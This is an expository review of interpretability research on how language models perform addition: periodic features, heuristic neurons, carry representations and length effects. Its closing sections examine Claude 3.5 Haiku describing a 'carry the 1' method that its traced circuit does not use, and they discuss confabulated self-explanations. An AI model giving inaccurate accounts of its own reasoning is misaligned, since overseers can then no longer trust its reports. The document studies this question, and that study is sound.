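For period 10, the cosines of 36 and 59 are about −0.81 and 0.81, and both sines are about −0.59. The identity gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), which is about −1, the cosine of 180°. This requires multiplying a value that depends on 36 by one that depends on 59. Attention only brings the two sets of waves to the same place, and no weighted sum of them contains a wave in a+b, for much the same reason that Claude cannot detect a sum in one step. The MLPs have to create that wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use an identity like this one but could not isolate the calculation. The identity is not the only possibility, because very small networks can also learn a different method called the Pizza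 algorithm.

The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models. Its helix for the input numbers works as expected, but its helix for the sum has a weaker effect on the answer. The researchers think Llama probably uses a modified procedure, and suspect that the design of its MLPs is part of the reason. This is a significant gap in the account because Llama makes by far the fewest mistakes of the three models.

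### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined models' neurons to find out whether models learn a general procedure for arithmetic or memorise answers. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four basic operations, with numbers up to 300.

The researchers mainly studied the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters. They replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. Six attention heads and the MLPs were enough for addition. Three of these heads are used in all four operations, and each copies either the first number, the second number or the operation sign to the last token. From layer 16 on, a probe could read the right answer at the last token. In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to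 get the sums right.

The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers, much as Ameisen and colleagues later did for Claude's features, and checked which answers the neuron promoted. One neuron in the last layer responds to sums roughly in the 250s, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259. Another, in layer 17, responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Others respond to a digit pattern, such as a 6 in the tens place of the sum. In subtraction, some neurons respond when the two numbers are equal, and promote 0.

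Each of these rules is crude, and the researchers call the collection a bag of heuristics. Many rules each raise the scores of a set of numbers a little. The right answer gets support from most of them, though no single rule is enough to produce it.

Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 per cent match at least one kind of rule. The standard for a match is fairly loose. The researchers compare the problems to which a rule applies with an equal number of problems on which the neuron is most active, and count a match if the two sets overlap by at least 60 per cent. They defined the kinds of rule by looking at the plots, and acknowledge that people may see categories there that the model does not use.

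The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which it applied fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. One would expect accuracy to stay above zero if several rules support each answer. For each problem, they then switched off a limited number of the neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 applicable neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and in the earlier versions they tested from its training.

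The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. This suggests that the errors did not come from a lack of rules.

Nikankin and colleagues knew of the work on GPT-2-XL and regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. They conclude that the models neither memorise the answers nor follow a robust algorithm.

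### One addition module for numbers, months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, combines both 2024 ideas. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier research showed that language models represent the months on a separate circle with twelve positions. The obvious guess is that the model moves six positions around this circle, from August to February.

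To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does all this in one forward pass, and the addition happens mainly in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token.

The researchers trained a search procedure to locate the small part of the residual stream that holds one quantity, such as the starting month. They tested the result by swapping that part between prompts. If they take it from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April", the model should answer December, two months after October. Just before the layer-18 MLP, such swaps worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swaps of the answer now worked. The same change happened at the same layer for weekdays and hours, and less cleanly for plain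 sums.

The researchers also moved results from one task to another. When they put the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they put the result from "six months after August" into a plain sum, it tended to output 14. The second experiment worked in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. Such errors are to be expected from circles whose longest period is 100.

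The transplanted results gave different numbers for adding three months and adding fifteen months. This is hard to explain if the model moves around a circle of twelve months, where both lead to the same place. For questions the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the transplant still produced the right sum, here 30, in 63 per cent of cases. The model often seems to add correctly and then fail to convert the sum into a month.

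*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a wider range of questions about months. Llama 3.1 8B answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy dropped quickly for larger sums and was only 36.3 per cent overall. Even though further training on the task rewarded the right month, it sharpened the base-ten circles the model already had, those for periods 2, 5 and 10.

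Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding and found 28 in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the MLP left it at 86 per cent. With one exception, the neurons that matter for problems about months, weekdays and hours are all among these 28.

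Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and adds its output to the circle with the same period. For example, one neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Two others deal with parity, and when only these two are switched off, some probability shifts from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. Each neuron contributes an arrow on its circle, and the arrows from neurons with the same period add up to one that points at the right remainder.

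These neurons may also explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting point and the other from the number to add. Their output is then the kind of product that the formula for adding angles needs. In plain sums, both values depend on both numbers, but multiplying them still produces products of the two numbers' waves. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model uses this multiplication, but they do not show that it carries out the trigonometric identity.

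They also turned the circles directly, using probes trained only on plain addition to set the angles to those of a different sum. The model then named the month, weekday or hour for the new sum, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's own summary, acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete. At normal size, other signals in the network may outweigh the circles.

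### Whether these are rival mechanisms

The helix and heuristics studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the difference between their accounts can't be due only to studying different models. I think the accounts are mostly compatible. For example, the heuristics study would describe a neuron that responds to every fifth number as a rule about remainders, while the helix study would describe it as a wave with period 5.

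The 28 neurons in Llama are the most direct evidence for this, because each responds like a rule and writes to the circle with the matching period, but they all come from one layer of one model.

The disagreement over the word "algorithm" is more substantial. Independent rules could work well for some sums and poorly for others, whereas rules that all implement one formula should use the same small set of neurons for every sum. Llama's shared module looks more like a single formula, because the same neurons add hours, months and plain numbers. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found vary in strength, which looks more like a set of independent rules. A network that approximates a formula with imperfect parts could show both patterns.

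The accounts conflict over attention. Zhou and colleagues give it the main role in finding remainders, while the other studies find that attention mostly moves numbers to the last token and the MLPs add them. Both could be right, since the models differ and GPT-2-XL had extra training. The filter may also be misleading. If attention delivers the input numbers as short waves, filtering those out would remove what the MLPs need to compute the last digit, even if attention did none of the adding.

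Claude's features partly fit the waves. "Ends in 5" repeats every ten numbers, like a wave with period 10, and "near 92" acts like a wave with a long period. But a wave with period 10 that peaks at numbers ending in 6 is still at 81 per cent of its height at numbers ending in 5 or 7. To respond to a single last digit, a feature has to combine waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, and "_6 + _9" has to do this for both numbers at once. Other features, such as those for "simple numbers" and for numbers that start with 95, follow no regular period, so waves don't describe them usefully.

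Some of this sharpness may come from the replacement model, whose training penalises having many features active at once. A wave is positive for about half of all numbers, while a feature for numbers ending in a particular digit is active for only a tenth. The training therefore favours narrow features even if the original model computes with waves.

The interventions on Claude are consistent with both an addition table and a clock. Swapping "_6 + _9" for "_9 + _9" changed the last digit from 5 to 8, as either mechanism would. On a clock, the angle for period 10 would move from 180° to 288°, which is the position of 8. A better test would be to build an attribution graph for addition in Llama 3.1 8B and see how the graph's features relate to the 28 neurons. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method outside Anthropic, to a case that researchers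 already understood.

### How much each account leaves unexplained

The studies measure their success in different ways:

| Study and model | What the researchers kept or replaced | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | kept six attention heads and all MLPs, averaged out the rest | 97% of the normalised score for the right sum |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | replaced one number's vector with the helix | 86% of the effect of the real vector |
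| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | replaced the inputs of important neurons with fitted waves | about 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
| Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | kept 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, switched off the others there | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |

The 97 per cent figure looks best but is the least informative about how the model adds. It shows that the researchers found the right components, but they left the MLPs, where the adding happens, fully intact. They never replaced the neurons with idealised versions of their rules to test whether the rules alone give the right sums. The two tests on GPT-J do replace the model's activity with a formula, which is much more demanding, so a lower figure is unsurprising.

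The result for the 28 neurons also needs careful interpretation, because every other layer still worked normally. The model lost accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods. They did not study how the model converts 14 into February. There is no comparable figure for GPT-2-XL, because Zhou and colleagues removed waves to show that the model needs them but did not test across all sums whether the prominent waves are enough.

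All these models read and write the numbers in question as single tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Google's Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so it must need a further procedure to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues likewise warn that their conclusions might not hold for models that split numbers this way, because the methods people learn at school also handle one digit at a time.

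## What happens to the carry inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation includes carrying a 1, but tracing the model's circuit turned up no such step. Other models might have one, and longer sums might require it.

### How an estimate can replace the carry

In Haiku's circuit for 36+59, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to determine the answer, 95, because the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The same method works for any sum when the estimate is that close, because every other number with the right last digit is more than 5 away from the estimate.

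This fails if the estimate is too rough. If the magnitude path had only the tens digits of 36 and 59, its best estimate would be 89, because the numbers from 30 to 39 average 34.5 and those from 50 to 59 average 54.5. Since 89 is closer to 85 than to the correct sum, 95, the model would answer 85, as a person who forgot the carry would. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, this scheme gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and 10 are ties. The answer is ten too low when the last digits add up to 15 or more, and ten too high when they add up to 3 or less.

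Representing each number slightly more precisely fixes this. If the model represents each number to within 2, the estimate is off by at most 4 and the scheme always works. For example, it could place 36 in the range 35–39 and 59 in the range 55–59, whose midpoints, 37 and 57, add up to 94. The 6 and the 9 then affect the answer both roughly, through the estimate, and exactly, through the last digit, so the model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 into the tens column. This fits the experiments on Haiku, in which suppressing the last-digit features left "near 92" mostly intact.

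The tolerance is still 5 when the numbers get longer, so the estimate has to become more precise relative to the sum. For two ten-digit numbers, it would have to be accurate to within a few parts in ten billion. A model could avoid this by repeating the method. Once it has the last two digits, it needs the sum's position between 0 and 999 only to within 50, and once it has the last three, it needs the position between 0 and 9,999 only to within 500. This wouldn't require a separate carry either, but each of these positions would have to account for all the digits to its right. Alternatively, the model could work out each column by itself and pass a carry between columns, as people do at school.

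### Separate neurons for separate digits

Some models seem to handle the digits separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for the neurons responsible for each digit in two sizes of Llama 3 and in OLMo 2 7B, which all write a three-digit answer as a single token. They ran 1,000 three-digit additions without carries and scored each MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguished the digit pairs in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 probably belongs to the units group, since all three sums have 7+1 in the last column.

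They then swapped the activity of one group between two sums. When the model ran 347+231 (= 578) with the units group's activity from 261+512 (= 773), it answered 573. Over 200 pairs, Llama 3 8B gave exactly the predicted mixture of digits in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The larger Llama did so in only 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. So the groups affect their own digits but leave a lot unexplained, especially in the larger model. The groups are also large, together containing about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B.

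The researchers next tried swaps that should produce a carry. They again started from 347+231=578 but took the units group's activity from 347+415, where 7+5 is 12. The answer should be 582 if the units group also sent a carry to the tens, and 572 if it only set the last digit. The probability of the uncarried answer rose the most, and that of the carried answer rose much less. A similar swap of the tens group favoured the uncarried answer, 528, over 628. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry.

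The experiment could hardly have found those mechanisms. None of the 1,000 sums used to select neurons had a carry, so a neuron that responds only to carries would have been inactive on all of them, scored low and stayed out of every group. The swap would then have left it at its value for 347+231, which has no carry. The experiment also covered only MLP layers. Its result shows that swapping the neurons that set the last digit does not transfer the carry, which resembles the separate ones-digit path in Haiku. But it doesn't show what adjusts the tens digit when there is a carry.

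### Reading a carry and using one

Researchers can also look for the carry directly with probes. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to tell whether a three-digit sum had a carry in a given column. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy began to rise steadily around layer 14 and was close to 100 per cent for every column by layer 19. The individual digits of the sum became reliably readable only after about layer 28.

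The carries seem to come before the digits, as in the school method, but Yan acknowledges that the order in which information appears does not show that the model follows that method. Yan also trained probes to identify the whole sum, and their accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and levelled off near 100 per cent from layer 19. The carry and the sum therefore become readable at almost the same depth, and the carry can be worked out from the sum. In 147+255=402, the tens digits add up to 9 but the answer has a 0 in that place, so a 1 must have come in from the ones.

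The probe may also be adding the digits itself, which it could do once both last digits are available in a suitable form. Baeumel and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, information about the two numbers reaches the last token at about layers 15 and 16, close to where Yan's carry probes start to improve. Part of that improvement may simply come from the numbers arriving.

To show that a model uses a carry, researchers have to change the carry inside the model and get the answer that the change implies. They also have to choose the sums carefully. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in models, includes such a test on two-digit addition. Swapping activations between sums with and without a carry seemed to show that Llama represents the carry at the last token in its middle layers. But in the sums tested, the tens digit of the answer always changed along with the carry,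 and *MIB* says that the swap probably moved the tens digit.

Different sums could show whether a swap moves only the carry or the finished tens digit. For example, 31+53=84 has no carry, and 26+49=75 has one. If the swap moves only the carry from the second sum to the first, the answer should be 94, because the tens are now 3+5+1. If it moves the finished tens digit, the answer should be 74. A probe could be equally accurate in both cases.

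Such swaps work well in at least one network, though it is not a general language model. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. The best model got 89 per cent of the products exactly right with a space between the digits, but only 1 per cent without the spaces. The model predicts each digit at the space before it. In a middle layer, the vectors at these spaces lie on a ring, ordered by the size of the incoming carry, which can be as large as 30 in these multiplications.

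The researchers replaced the vector at one of these spaces with the vector from another multiplication that had nearly the same column sum but a different carry. For one of the middle columns, the model then produced the digit implied by the new carry in up to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. When they varied the size of the difference between the two carries, that column's digit moved by the expected amount in 95–100 per cent of cases. Later layers could still have used the rest of the sequence to override the new vector, so these changes show that the network depends on what is stored there. Satariyan and colleagues point out that the stored value might be the carry or the column total with the carry already added, since their matching kept the rest of the total fixed. The result does show that a transformer can learn something close to carrying if its training requires it.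 The researchers trained this one on more examples with carries than an ordinary sample would contain.

### A carry with values between whole numbers

The most detailed evidence from a pre-trained language model comes from *The Shape of Addition* (2026), in which Wen, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token from left to right, so each digit has to include any carry from columns it has not yet written. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2.

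The researchers mainly examined the last layer as the model predicts a digit in the middle of the answer. They mapped the vectors there in two dimensions and found ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write. Each cluster contains three strands, one for each value of the carry. An answer digit of 3 can come from a column that adds up to 3 with no carry, to 2 with a carry of 1, or to 1 with a carry of 2, and the model's activity differs between these cases. A probe could predict the incoming carry with 96.84 per cent accuracy.

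Within the map, vectors also seem to be ordered by how close a column is to receiving a larger carry. Wen and colleagues express this with a number they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so Φ is 1.4+0.11=1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so the answer starts with a 6, and the full sum is 651.

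Φ is an estimate of size. The numbers to the right of the hundreds column are 23, 92 and 36. They add up to 151, so Φ is 151 divided by 100, or 1.51. If the model has an approximate version of Φ and rounds it down, it combines a rough size with an exact column sum, much as Haiku combines "near 92" with "ends in 5".

Wen and colleagues propose that the model's version of Φ contains random noise, and that the model makes a mistake when the noise pushes the value past a whole number. If so, errors should be rare when Φ is about 1.5 and common when it is close to 1 or 2. The measured errors fit this pattern fairly well, with an R² of 0.80, and the best fit puts the typical size of the noise at about 0.05. With that much noise, a wrong carry is very unlikely at a carry potential of 1.51, but the formula gives it about a one-in-three chance at 1.02. In the school method the carry is always a whole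 number, so someone who has worked out that a column adds up to 10 is no more likely to miss the carry than someone whose column adds up to 17.

The researchers also tried to change the carry. They took columns whose digits add up to 3 (or 13 or 23) and computed the direction from vectors with a carry of 1 to vectors with a carry of 2. Pushing a vector along this direction changed the model's digit from 4 to 5, and vectors from cases the model had gotten wrong needed a smaller push. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in these columns a carry of 1 always gives a 4 and a carry of 2 always gives a 5, so the direction may just mean "write 5 and not 4". The *MIB* test has the same ambiguity. At the last layer, where the model is about to write the digit, such a direction would work even if there were no carry.

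To correct the model's errors, Wen and colleagues read the column sum and the carry with separate probes and recomputed each digit from them. The model originally got 86.26 per cent of digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0 per cent when they replaced the probe's carry with the true one, but only to 90.5 per cent when they replaced the probe's column sum instead. So the activations contain a good column sum even for many digits that the model gets wrong, and the carry is the less reliable part. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that computes either.

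### Long chains of carries

Models that write from left to right have a particular problem with sums like 147+255, where the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the units. 7+5 carries a 1 to the tens, and 4+5+1 then carries a 1 to the hundreds, so the answer starts with 4. The tens digits alone add up to 9, which isn't enough to determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. If the next column adds up to 8 or less, it cannot send a carry, and if it adds up to 10 or more, it certainly does. Only a sum of 9 leaves the question open, and there the model has to guess. The researchers tested Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which write one digit at a time, on five kinds of sum:

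| Example | Tens digits add up to | Is one column enough for the first digit? |
|---|---|---|
| 231+124=355 | 5 | yes, no carry |
| 236+125=361 | 5 | yes, no carry |
| 252+163=415 | 11 | yes, carry |
| 246+155=401 | 9 | no |
| 256+142=398 | 9 | no |

Both models did well on the first three kinds and struggled with the last two. The probe results were consistent with this. When the models were about to write the first digit, probes could read the last digit of the answer with at most 24 per cent accuracy at any layer. The tens digit was easier to read. If the models had worked through the sum from the right before writing anything, the last digit should have been available by then.

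The researchers calculate that looking one column ahead should get the first digit right in 97.4 per cent of cases, because it determines the carry for 18 of the 19 possible column sums and guesses correctly half the time when the sum is 9. With no worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.12 per cent and Mistral 94.60. But the calculation treats all 19 sums as equally common, and 10 of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9, so for randomly chosen digits the rule should be right about 95 per cent of the time. Mistral is close to that and Gemma does a little better, so Gemma may sometimes look more than one column ahead. The pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence for the rule than the overall score.

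A model that looks only one column ahead and a model with a noisy estimate of Φ make similar mistakes when adding two numbers. If the next column adds up to 9, Φ is at least 0.9 and may be slightly more or less than 1, depending on the columns beyond it. A model that ignores those columns, or represents them poorly, will get these cases wrong.

Larger models also make errors of this kind. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each and give only the answer. All the models that did not run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Many errors, including most of Claude's, involved what the researchers call close carries, where the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. GPT-5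 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often shifted one of the numbers by some digits before adding instead.

Close-carry errors seem to occur largely independently. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it should correctly answer a sum containing n close carries with probability (1−p)ⁿ. For example, a model that errs on 2 per cent of close carries would correctly answer about 74 per cent of sums containing 15. Bie and colleagues selected sums with 15 close carries and found that the first mistake came roughly where this formula predicts, though several models did better on the last close carry.

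A model could follow a general procedure and still make independent slips, just as a person who carries correctly but has a small chance of a slip in each column would fail on most long sums. The evidence against the school procedure is that so many slips happen at column sums of 9 and 10, where a small error in an estimate would change the carry. This evidence comes only from answers, though. The longer answers take many forward passes, and some of these models may have reasoned in writing before they replied, so not all the errors can count as failures of mental arithmetic.

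*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which start with the answer hidden and can fill in its digits in different orders. One small model often filled in the digit at the far end of a long carry chain before any other digit in the chain. In all 751 such cases, it acted as if a carry came in when that column added up to 10 or more, and as if none came in when it added up to 8 or less. This was only a guess, because the incoming carry doesn't depend on the column's own digits. The model wrote the correct digit in the 441 cases where the guess was right and a wrong digit in the other 310. A second small model made only 18 errors on a set of 2,281 cases, compared with 332 for the first, so models of this type can learn to do better.

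Language models can be more accurate on sums with long carry chains than on sums that only appear to have them. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of Olmo-3 from different stages of training got 96.8 to 100 per cent right when a carry ran through every digit, but only 65.6 to 73.8 per cent right when the digits suggested a long chain without producing one. Although some prompts in this test allowed written reasoning, the gap suggests that the models may partly recognise a familiar pattern.

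### Whether the method changes with length

The carry method is the same for four digits as for eight. In an early study, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested whether the small model Gemma-2-2b also adds numbers of different lengths in the same way. They measured which attention heads mattered for every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. One set of heads mattered when both numbers had the same length, another when one number had a single digit, and a third in the remaining cases. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew and was higher when the longer number came first, although the order doesn't change the sum.

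Sun and colleagues interpret the different heads as evidence of different algorithms. But they tested only attention heads because they assumed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts, whereas later studies of other models found that MLPs do most of the adding. Gemma also splits numbers into single digits, so the distance between matching digits depends on how long the numbers are. The model could need different heads to fetch the digits and still combine them in the same way. Their data also show clearer differences between the three kinds of sum than between short and long sums of the same kind.

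A similar suspicion exists about Gemini Pro, a much larger model. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that a formula assuming one fixed procedure for all lengths describes the accuracy of two other models well but fails completely for Gemini Pro. The formula did fit when the prompt made Gemini Pro write out a prescribed digit-by-digit method. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may normally use different algorithms for different lengths, but this is a guess based only on the model's scores.

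Correct answers are not enough to show that a model has learned a general rule. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of "quus", an imaginary operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added smaller numbers, their past answers fit both rules. In the paper's experiments, models trained on addition were nearly perfect at the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed at longer ones.

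When a prompt gave Qwen3-32B a carrying rule and asked for every step, the model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its written steps followed the rule correctly in only 24 of these. At 35 digits it got 39 right. This shows that a model can reach the right total without correctly following the procedure it was given, though the test was not of mental arithmetic, since the model wrote out its steps.

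### Where "carried the 1" could be true

For a two-digit sum, looking one column ahead is always enough. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B write 95 as two tokens, so on 36+59 they have to choose the 9 before the 5. If they follow the rule that Baeumel and colleagues propose, they check whether 6+9 is more than 9 and, if so, add 1 to the tens. "Carried the 1" would then be roughly true of them, except for the order of the steps. Their errors on longer sums make this plausible, but they might instead choose the 9 from an estimate of the whole sum, and no intervention has yet distinguished the two.

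The evidence for carrying is strongest for Qwen3-4B on long sums, because its activity reflects the incoming carry separately from the digit it writes. Even so, "carried the 1" would be a loose description if the model estimates the size of everything to the right and rounds it down. There is good evidence that a probe can read the carry in models that write the whole answer as one token, such as Llama 3 8B on three-digit sums, but no evidence that these models use it. A separate carry is even less necessary for Haiku on 36+59, since its estimate already includes the extra ten.

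## Where the model's explanation of its sum comes from

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it got 95 makes several separate claims, and some are further from the circuit than others:

| Part of the reply | What the tracing found | Match |
|---|---|---|
| "I added the ones (6+9=15)" | a lookup feature for 6 and 9 that promotes numbers ending in 5 | partial |
| "carried the 1" | no carry; the estimate of the sum already includes the extra ten | none |
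| "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)" | no sum of the digits 3, 5 and 1; an estimate based on the size of both numbers | none |
| "resulting in 95" | "near 92" and "ends in 5" together favour 95 | correct |

The first claim comes closest to what Claude does, since Claude does combine the 6 with the 9. But the "_6 + _9" feature promotes every number ending in 5, not just 15. Since 6+9 is always 15, one could infer from this feature that there is a ten to carry, but nothing in the graph uses it that way.

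The magnitude path deals with the larger part of the numbers, but it doesn't add a 3 and a 5, so the claim about the tens doesn't describe it. One of its lookup features treats 59 as a number near 60, whereas someone adding in columns takes the 5 from 59 and ignores how close the number is to 60 until they add the carry.

The word "then" is also doubtful, because the two paths run in parallel. Leaving out the estimate is probably the reply's biggest fault, because the estimate makes carrying unnecessary.

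### A carry that the graph may have missed

The graph can't prove that Claude never carries, because it is incomplete and a carry could be hidden in what it leaves out.

The interventions on Claude itself are only weak evidence that the first digit of its answer doesn't depend on the ones digits. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for "ends in 6" as Claude added 36 and 59, it answered 98, and when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. Both answers still start with 9, but a person who carries correctly would also get 98 after misreading 36 as 39, or 91 after misreading 59 as 55.

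The experiment on the lookup feature is more informative. When the researchers suppressed "_6 + _9", Claude's probabilities spread over a range of only about 5. If Claude had worked out the tens column, including the carry, and lost only the last digit, there would have been ten possible answers, from 90 to 99. If it had lost the carry as well, there would have been twenty, from 80 to 99. Claude still had more precise information about the size of the sum than a tens digit can provide, so it must have gotten it another way. A carry could still play a minor part alongside the estimate.

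### What the researchers traced

Lindsey and colleagues' second graph, for the conversation, traces back from the number 95, which the model writes twice, once as the answer and once at the end of its explanation. They presumably traced from the first, since the model could produce the second by copying. The graph's features match those for the bare prompt, so Claude probably doesn't switch to carrying when someone asks for the sum in ordinary English.

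The paper includes no graph for the words of the explanation, so we don't know which features led Claude to write "carried", or whether any of them depended on the earlier calculation. In principle, we could use the same method to find out, by tracing the arrows back from "carried" to see whether they lead to the sum features at the position where Claude worked out 95, or only to the written numbers and to features related to school arithmetic.

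Tracing the "15" would also be useful. Claude writes it after "6+9=", so it has to solve this small sum in a new forward pass, and it may well use the "_6 + _9" feature again. The feature would then help to produce the explanation, but the explanation still wouldn't be a report on how the feature contributed to 95.

No published study seems to have traced these words since then or repeated the experiment on a newer model, although a small follow-up would be easy to miss. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* comes closest, but it examines carries that models write down before they answer.

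A newer model's reply would also be harder to interpret, because Anthropic published a description of the two paths in March 2025 and later models may have been trained on it. If such a model said that it estimates the sum and works out the last digit separately, it might only be repeating what people have written about Claude.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different learning processes. The model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, but learns to add through training that doesn't prescribe a method. Anthropic's plain-language summary says only that the reply "may reflect" this difference.

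Suppose a training text contains "36+59=95". Training adjusts the network's connections so that 95 becomes more likely after the equals sign. Any set of connections that achieves this will do, and the text doesn't show how to calculate the sum. Suppose another text contains a pupil's explanation of how she added the ones and carried the 1. Training makes those words more likely in that context, but it never compares them with the connections that produce 95. A model can therefore become good at both adding and explaining addition even if its explanations have nothing to do with how it adds.

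The contrast between learning to add and learning to explain the addition is less sharp than it sounds, because the same training procedure adjusts the same network for both. Claude must also have developed some internal way of producing explanations, and no one prescribed that either. But the training text included many people's descriptions of how they add, which Claude could learn to reproduce, and no description of Claude's own method.

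Developers then train the model to act as an assistant. This training could reduce the mismatch if it rewarded accurate self-reports, but someone who sees only the text can't tell whether a self-report is accurate. They might well prefer an explanation that describes carrying, which they recognize as a valid method, to one that mentions a sum near 92, which sounds like a guess.

This account is plausible, but the researchers don't report an experiment that tests it. If it is right, Claude's explanation should depend on how people usually solve a sum, regardless of how Claude solved it. For 99+99, many people would add 100+100 and subtract 2. If Claude described this shortcut while its graph showed the usual two paths, that would support the account. Researchers could also suppress the magnitude path while Claude answers and see whether its explanation changes.

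### What the model could have known

Claude might have been unable to give an accurate account even in principle. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this is true of language models in general. When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the explanation is produced by running the model again. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to things like the training data, the model's parameters or its activations, and the model's explanation can't reflect these if the model cannot access them while writing it.

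The argument works for the training data and the parameters, which the model can't look up, but not for activations, because attention can still reach the vectors at the position where Claude worked out 95. The follow-up question doesn't change those vectors, because attention only reaches backwards. Even if the program runs the model again from the beginning, it gets the same vectors there.

However, an attention layer can fetch only what earlier layers have computed. If "near 92" first appears halfway through the stack, attention at a later token can fetch it only in the second half, and only the layers after that can turn it into words. The model therefore has more layers left to report early results, such as the last digits of the two numbers, than late ones.

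To write "I estimated the sum", Claude would also need a connection from features like "near 92" to words about estimating. The "near 92" feature makes numbers around 92 more likely as the next token. Training was unlikely to create a connection to words about estimating, because people wrote the explanations in the training text, and those explanations didn't depend on what was happening inside Claude. To write "carried the 1", Claude needed only the visible numbers and a familiar phrase.

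The model could in principle have reported accurately how it did the sum, but training may not have rewarded it for doing so. Experiments on introspection could test whether models ever use this kind of access to their own computation.

### Four readings of the reply

The most natural reading is that Claude confabulated, meaning that it gave a sincere-sounding account not derived from the process it described. Lindsey and colleagues lean toward this reading when they say the model lacks "metacognitive" insight into its ability to add. It fits the evidence well, since Claude could have produced the whole reply from the visible numbers.

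But the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its calculation does not alone prove confabulation. The explanation could depend on the calculation and still misdescribe it, as a witness can misdescribe an accident they saw. A confabulated explanation can also happen to be true. If Claude had carried the 1, the same sentence would have been correct even if it had come entirely from familiar phrases. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find out what the explanation depended on.

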